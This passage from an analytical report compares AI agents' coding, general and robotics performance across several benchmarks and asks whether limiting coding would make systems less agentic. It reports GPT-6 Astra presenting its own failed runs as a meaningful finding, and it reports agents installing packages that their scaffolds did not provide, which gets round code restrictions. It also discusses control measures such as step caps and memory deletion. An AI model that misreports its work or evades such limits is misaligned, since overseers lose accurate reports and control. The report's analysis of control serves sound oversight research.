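These scores probably include credit for partly finished tasks, so they can't be converted directly into horizons. In the *CUAWright* experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 29 of 105 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, or 28%. If every task took a person 1.6 hours and β were 0.6, that would imply a horizon of about half an hour, compared with about two minutes for the best models of March 2025. This crude estimate is still only about a fiftieth of 27 hours, but the 27-hour figure is for newer models. According to Fithian's analysis, the rise from two minutes to 30 may have been easier than further gains will be.

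Progress has been uneven, and how easily a computer can check the result may matter more than whether the work involves code. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because results can be checked automatically. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This fits the same pattern, since a computer can easily check whether a run was won.

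Work that depends on judgment has lagged behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Better programming ability would not obviously help with either task.

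A similar gap may exist within technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with data on how AI performs inside two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a critic of such extrapolations, and the method itself may account for part of the difference. But a large gap is plausible, since METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, with complete instructions and results that a program can grade. If gaps this wide occur in code-heavy research, coding skill cannot be the only limit on agents.

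### Whether the best coding models lead elsewhere

OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are close in general ability but differ in programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index but trails it by three on the index's software version. If programming ability had a large effect of its own on agents' success, Fable should do better than Astra at other agentic work that uses code.

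Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the quality criteria.

GDPx is a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the companies' next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, first and second, even though Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at software engineering. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which Astra also beat Fable at controlling a simulated humanoid robot.

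| Test | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | Fable 5.1: 164 |
| Software version of the index | GPT-6 Astra: 164 | Fable 5.1: 167 |
| Epoch AI's own work | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.1: 65% |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3% | Fable 5.2: 16.4% |
| Humanoid robot | GPT-6.2 Astra: 71.0 | Fable 5.2: 57.5 |

The models that were better at programming did not lead in any of the three tests of other work, which counts against a large separate effect of coding skill. However, the evidence is weak because it comes from a single pair of companies, and the three-point difference in software is small. With the slope of 0.1 from the earlier example, three points would raise a score from 50% to 57%. GDPx has so few tasks that the lead there could be due to chance. Both companies' safety filters also sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology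 and alignment, which lowers their models' scores.

High general ability did not guarantee success either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks in November 2026. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the general index.

### Robots that act through code

Artificial Analysis tested how well models could control a robot through code. Each model ran in a scaffold built for coding agents and operated a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes in which it could write notes and programs. It then started afresh in ten new scenes with only those files.

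GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The results depended heavily on the task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Astra also succeeded in every episode of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put five dishes in the rack, and no attempt at loading a washing machine ended with any items inside.

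All these models can write working programs, so their failures with dishes and laundry probably have other causes. A program can calculate where a piano key is and move a finger there. But clothes change shape when the robot grips them, and a plate can slip, so the robot has to see what is happening and adjust its grip. More coding skill might help a model write better code for these adjustments, but only if the model can perceive what went wrong.

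Vision matters in other robot tests too. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells data and evaluations. When Astra chose the robot's movements directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, against 30% for a conventional control program. When it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. Controlling the movements directly therefore helped Astra a great deal, but it did not need to write a program to do so.

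*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) links the model's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning. OpenAI had shown Astra building three-dimensional models of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. An OpenAI employee then gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five tries. Demonstrations like these do not show how often Astra succeeds, but they suggest an ability, used in both design and robotics, that programming tests would miss.

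*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), covers RoboColiseum, a simulated test in which four general-purpose models used the same control system. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%. The general-purpose models did better on following instructions and understanding space than systems built specially for robots, but all four lost to one such system on manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Noise in the camera image or an obstructed lens lowered every model's score.

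In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once told to hold the handles. It first failed because it lacked knowledge of how to hold things, not because of its coding or vision.

These weaknesses may not last long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot systems by their odds of beating a reference system called π0. The leader's odds grew more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous year. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 drove this acceleration. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot system. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the field.

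### What better coding alone would change

Suppose a developer makes a model better at programming and changes nothing else. The four explanations predict different results in four kinds of work:

| Explanation | Spreadsheet analysis | Contract negotiation | Visual design | Physical manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | None | None | None | None |
| Separate coding ability | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
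| Agentic ability | None | None | None | None |
| Code as the tool | Gain, until programs rarely fail | Almost none | Gain in producing the design | Gain in planned movements |

These predictions are inferences, since no study described here has improved only a model's coding and then tested the model in all four settings. Negotiation would be the most informative setting, because an agent would have hardly any use for a program there. If improving only a model's coding also made it a better negotiator, the use of code as a tool could not explain the gain.

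Outside software, coding skill helps agents most in spreadsheet analysis. In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI estimates that agents need only a terminal for about 15% of the tasks and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%, particularly in spreadsheets. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

But many errors in analysis are not programming errors. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its program worked as written, and a better programmer could have made the same mistake.

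An agent has little use for code when negotiating a contract. It might write a program to compare two drafts or calculate the cost of a payment schedule, but most of the work is figuring out what the other side wants, deciding what to concede and wording the clauses. Coding scores would still help predict success, because models with high general ability tend to be good at both coding and negotiation. A test of reading or legal reasoning should predict it at least as well.

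In **visual design**, working code can still produce a poor graphic. Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch AI's style. Its chart had so much information that readers would have struggled to follow it, whereas a human designer made a simple one. Yet Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated the making of such charts. Coding scores may therefore predict whether a model can carry out a precise design, but they are little guide to its taste.

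**Physical manipulation** tasks divide in a similar way. A model that programs better should be able to write more reliable routines for rigid objects in known positions, such as the piano and the abacus. For laundry, a coding score probably won't predict success well until models can see and handle soft objects well.

### Forecasting with coding scores

A coding score can be a good forecast even where coding skill has no effect, and the invented example from the start shows when to trust it. In that example, the coding test has loadings of 0.8 on general ability and 0.5 on coding ability, and the history test has a loading of 0.8 on general ability alone. Suppose that one kind of agent work, such as spreadsheet analysis, has loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, and that another, such as negotiation, has a loading of 0.8 on general ability alone. The correlations also depend on which models are compared.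 In the last two columns, the models' general abilities are only half as spread out, as they might be among a few leading models.

| Agent's work | Coding test, all models | History test, all models | Coding test, similar models | History test, similar models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet analysis | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Contract negotiation | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Across all models, the coding test predicts negotiation performance fairly well, but no better than the history test does. A law firm choosing among leading models would learn little from either test. For spreadsheets, the coding score stays useful even among similar models, as long as they still differ in how often their programs work. Once almost every program works, the coding score will be as little use for comparing similar models on spreadsheets as it is on negotiation.

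A few dozen realistic tasks from the intended job would be a better guide than any general coding score. They would also test the scaffold and the files that the agent will use. The pass mark matters too. The leading models achieved 65% on Epoch AI's work, but Hong and colleagues say a person would have had to reject or revise the models' output on every task.

### Capable systems that are less agentic

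Some developers may want a system that answers hard questions and analyses information well but is poor at pursuing goals on its own over many steps. If programming ability drives agents' success, they might build one by keeping the model weak at coding or preventing it from running code. The studies here were designed to answer other questions, so what follows about such restrictions is mostly inference.

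A model with high general ability and weak coding would be very unusual. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, LiveCodeBench, a programming test, had a loading of 0.926 on the general factor. A model two standard deviations above average in general ability should score 1.85 standard deviations above average in programming, give or take about 0.38. An average programming score would be almost five times that margin below the expected score. A developer would have to create such a model deliberately, perhaps by removing code from its training data. The Cohere experiments suggest that removing code would also make the model worse at reasoning in ordinary language.

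The weakness in coding might not last, either. When Mehta and colleagues trained a model on office tasks, it also became better at fixing software. A company that trained a model with weak coding skills for office work could accidentally restore some of those skills, and anyone with access to the model's weights could do so deliberately.

Blocking code execution is easier and does reduce what agents can do. But in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored higher with only a mouse and keyboard than the average model did with code. The restriction had a relatively small effect on one of the most capable models, the kind a cautious developer would most want to limit.

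It also gets weaker as models become more reliable. In the earlier invoice example, raising the accuracy of each click or keystroke from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the chance of getting all 1,200 right from 30% to 89%, and the agent would no longer need a program.

An agent may also find another way to run code. Epoch AI saw models on OSWorld install software packages for handling spreadsheets even though their scaffolds included no tool for running code. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages to extract contact details from documents. A desktop usually has a terminal window, and a spreadsheet program has formulas and macros, so a developer would have to restrict the whole computer to stop an agent from running code. Even then, the model could write a program in its answer and ask a person to run it.

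Some powerful actions need no code. An agent with fixed tools for sending email, making payments and hiring freelancers could carry out a long plan in the real world, and it could pay someone else to do any programming. Toropov's robot test suggests that a narrow set of tools limits an agent, but that limit comes from what the tools can do.

Preventing an assistant from running code would make it worse at analysing data, checking calculations and processing long lists of records, which are among the most useful and least worrying things that agents do. Its work may also be harder to check, because an accountant can read and rerun a short program but cannot easily review 1,200 clicks.

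How much a developer would weaken an agent by limiting its coding depends on which explanation is right. If coding is a separate cause of agent success, weaker coding should make an agent worse at every kind of long task. If code is a tool, blocking it would limit agents in spreadsheet work but barely affect negotiation. If success comes from general ability or from habits such as planning and checking, a model that can't code would keep most of its ability as an agent.

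In that last case, it would make more sense to limit long tasks directly, for instance by capping the number of steps, requiring a person's approval between stages or deleting the agent's memory. RoboColiseum provides a small amount of evidence that memory matters. With its full control system, a model put a block into a box in all four layouts tested. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Deleting an agent's memory would therefore make it less capable over many steps without reducing its programming ability, but it would also hinder agents doing long, harmless jobs.
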